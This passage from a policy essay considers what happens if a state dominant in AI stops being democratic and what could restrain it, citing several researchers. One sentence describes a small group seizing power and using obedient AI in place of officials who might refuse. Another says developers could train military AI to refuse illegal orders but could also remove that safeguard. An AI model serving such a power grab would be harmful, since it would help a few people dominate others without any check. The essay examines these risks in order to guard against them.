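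Based on this record, tolerating non-democracies with narrow conditions carries the lowest risk of war and foreign rule. The people harmed would be those living under governments that AI had made impossible to remove, and the history of earlier dictatorships does not show how many generations such governments could last.

### If the dominant state stops being a democracy

A democracy may stop being democratic while its promises are still in force. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of why democracies arose and survived, concludes that AI threatens them most by automating work on a large scale and possibly increasing inequality. Automated armies and cheaper repression add to the danger. Governments that do not need their citizens as workers or soldiers have less reason to listen to them. Pseudo-Xenophon, for example, thought poor Athenians had a fair claim to power because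 they rowed the fleet.

Amodei shares part of this worry. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among his concerns, after China's government, and notes that safeguards in some of them are already eroding. The United States, which has the strongest AI companies, has fallen on both the V-Dem and Polity scales. Davidson adds that a small group that seized power in the leading country might set out to dominate the rest of the world and could use obedient AI in place of officials who might refuse.

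Even a small yearly risk adds up if dominance is permanent. If a democracy had a 1 percent chance of becoming an autocracy each year, the chance of it doing so within 50 years would be about 40 percent. Its former allies would then face the same danger as everyone else, and the new autocracy would control any weapons, surveillance systems and export controls built to contain autocracies. A non-democracy deciding whether to accept democratic dominance therefore has to consider who might govern the dominant state later, as well as the intentions of its present government.

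### What could bind the strongest state

Some restraints could come from the dominant state's own laws. A legislature could require a vote on any large attack, even one that put none of the country's own troops at risk, which would close the gap that the Libya argument opened. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would require a significant human presence on the battlefield, detailed public reports on autonomous weapons, and independent observers in the command centers that control them. Requiring a human presence would deliberately keep some soldiers at risk, so governments would be reluctant to adopt the rule and tempted to drop it in a crisis. Developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controlled the training could remove that safeguard.

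A democracy's domestic laws would do little to reassure a foreign government, because the democracy could repeal them. An alliance could be more reassuring if several members had to agree before it used its most powerful AI systems against another state, and if each controlled chips or datacenters that the others needed. These conditions would make a sudden attack harder and would protect outsiders if one member stopped being democratic. They would not protect outsiders from a policy that all the members supported, such as shutting autocracies out of the AI economy.

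Weaker states would be safest if they had some power of their own. Sterbenz and Trager expect autonomous weapons to change little between states that can still hurt each other badly. If defensive AI spread widely, or if nuclear deterrents survived, a dominant democracy would have to bargain. Amodei objects that the chips needed for defense can also run a police state, and he compares selling them to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Sharing medicines, energy technology and tools for defending computer networks would be less dangerous, but would give weaker states less power to resist.

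The timing of any promise matters as much as its content. Aschenbrenner would offer noninterference once it was clear that the United States would win. By then, other governments would have little choice but to accept and no way to enforce the agreement. A deal made earlier, while China still had working nuclear weapons and the allies still controlled parts of the chip supply, could include inspections and penalties that applied to both sides. The leading democracy would have to accept limits before it knew whether it would ever be strong enough to ignore them.
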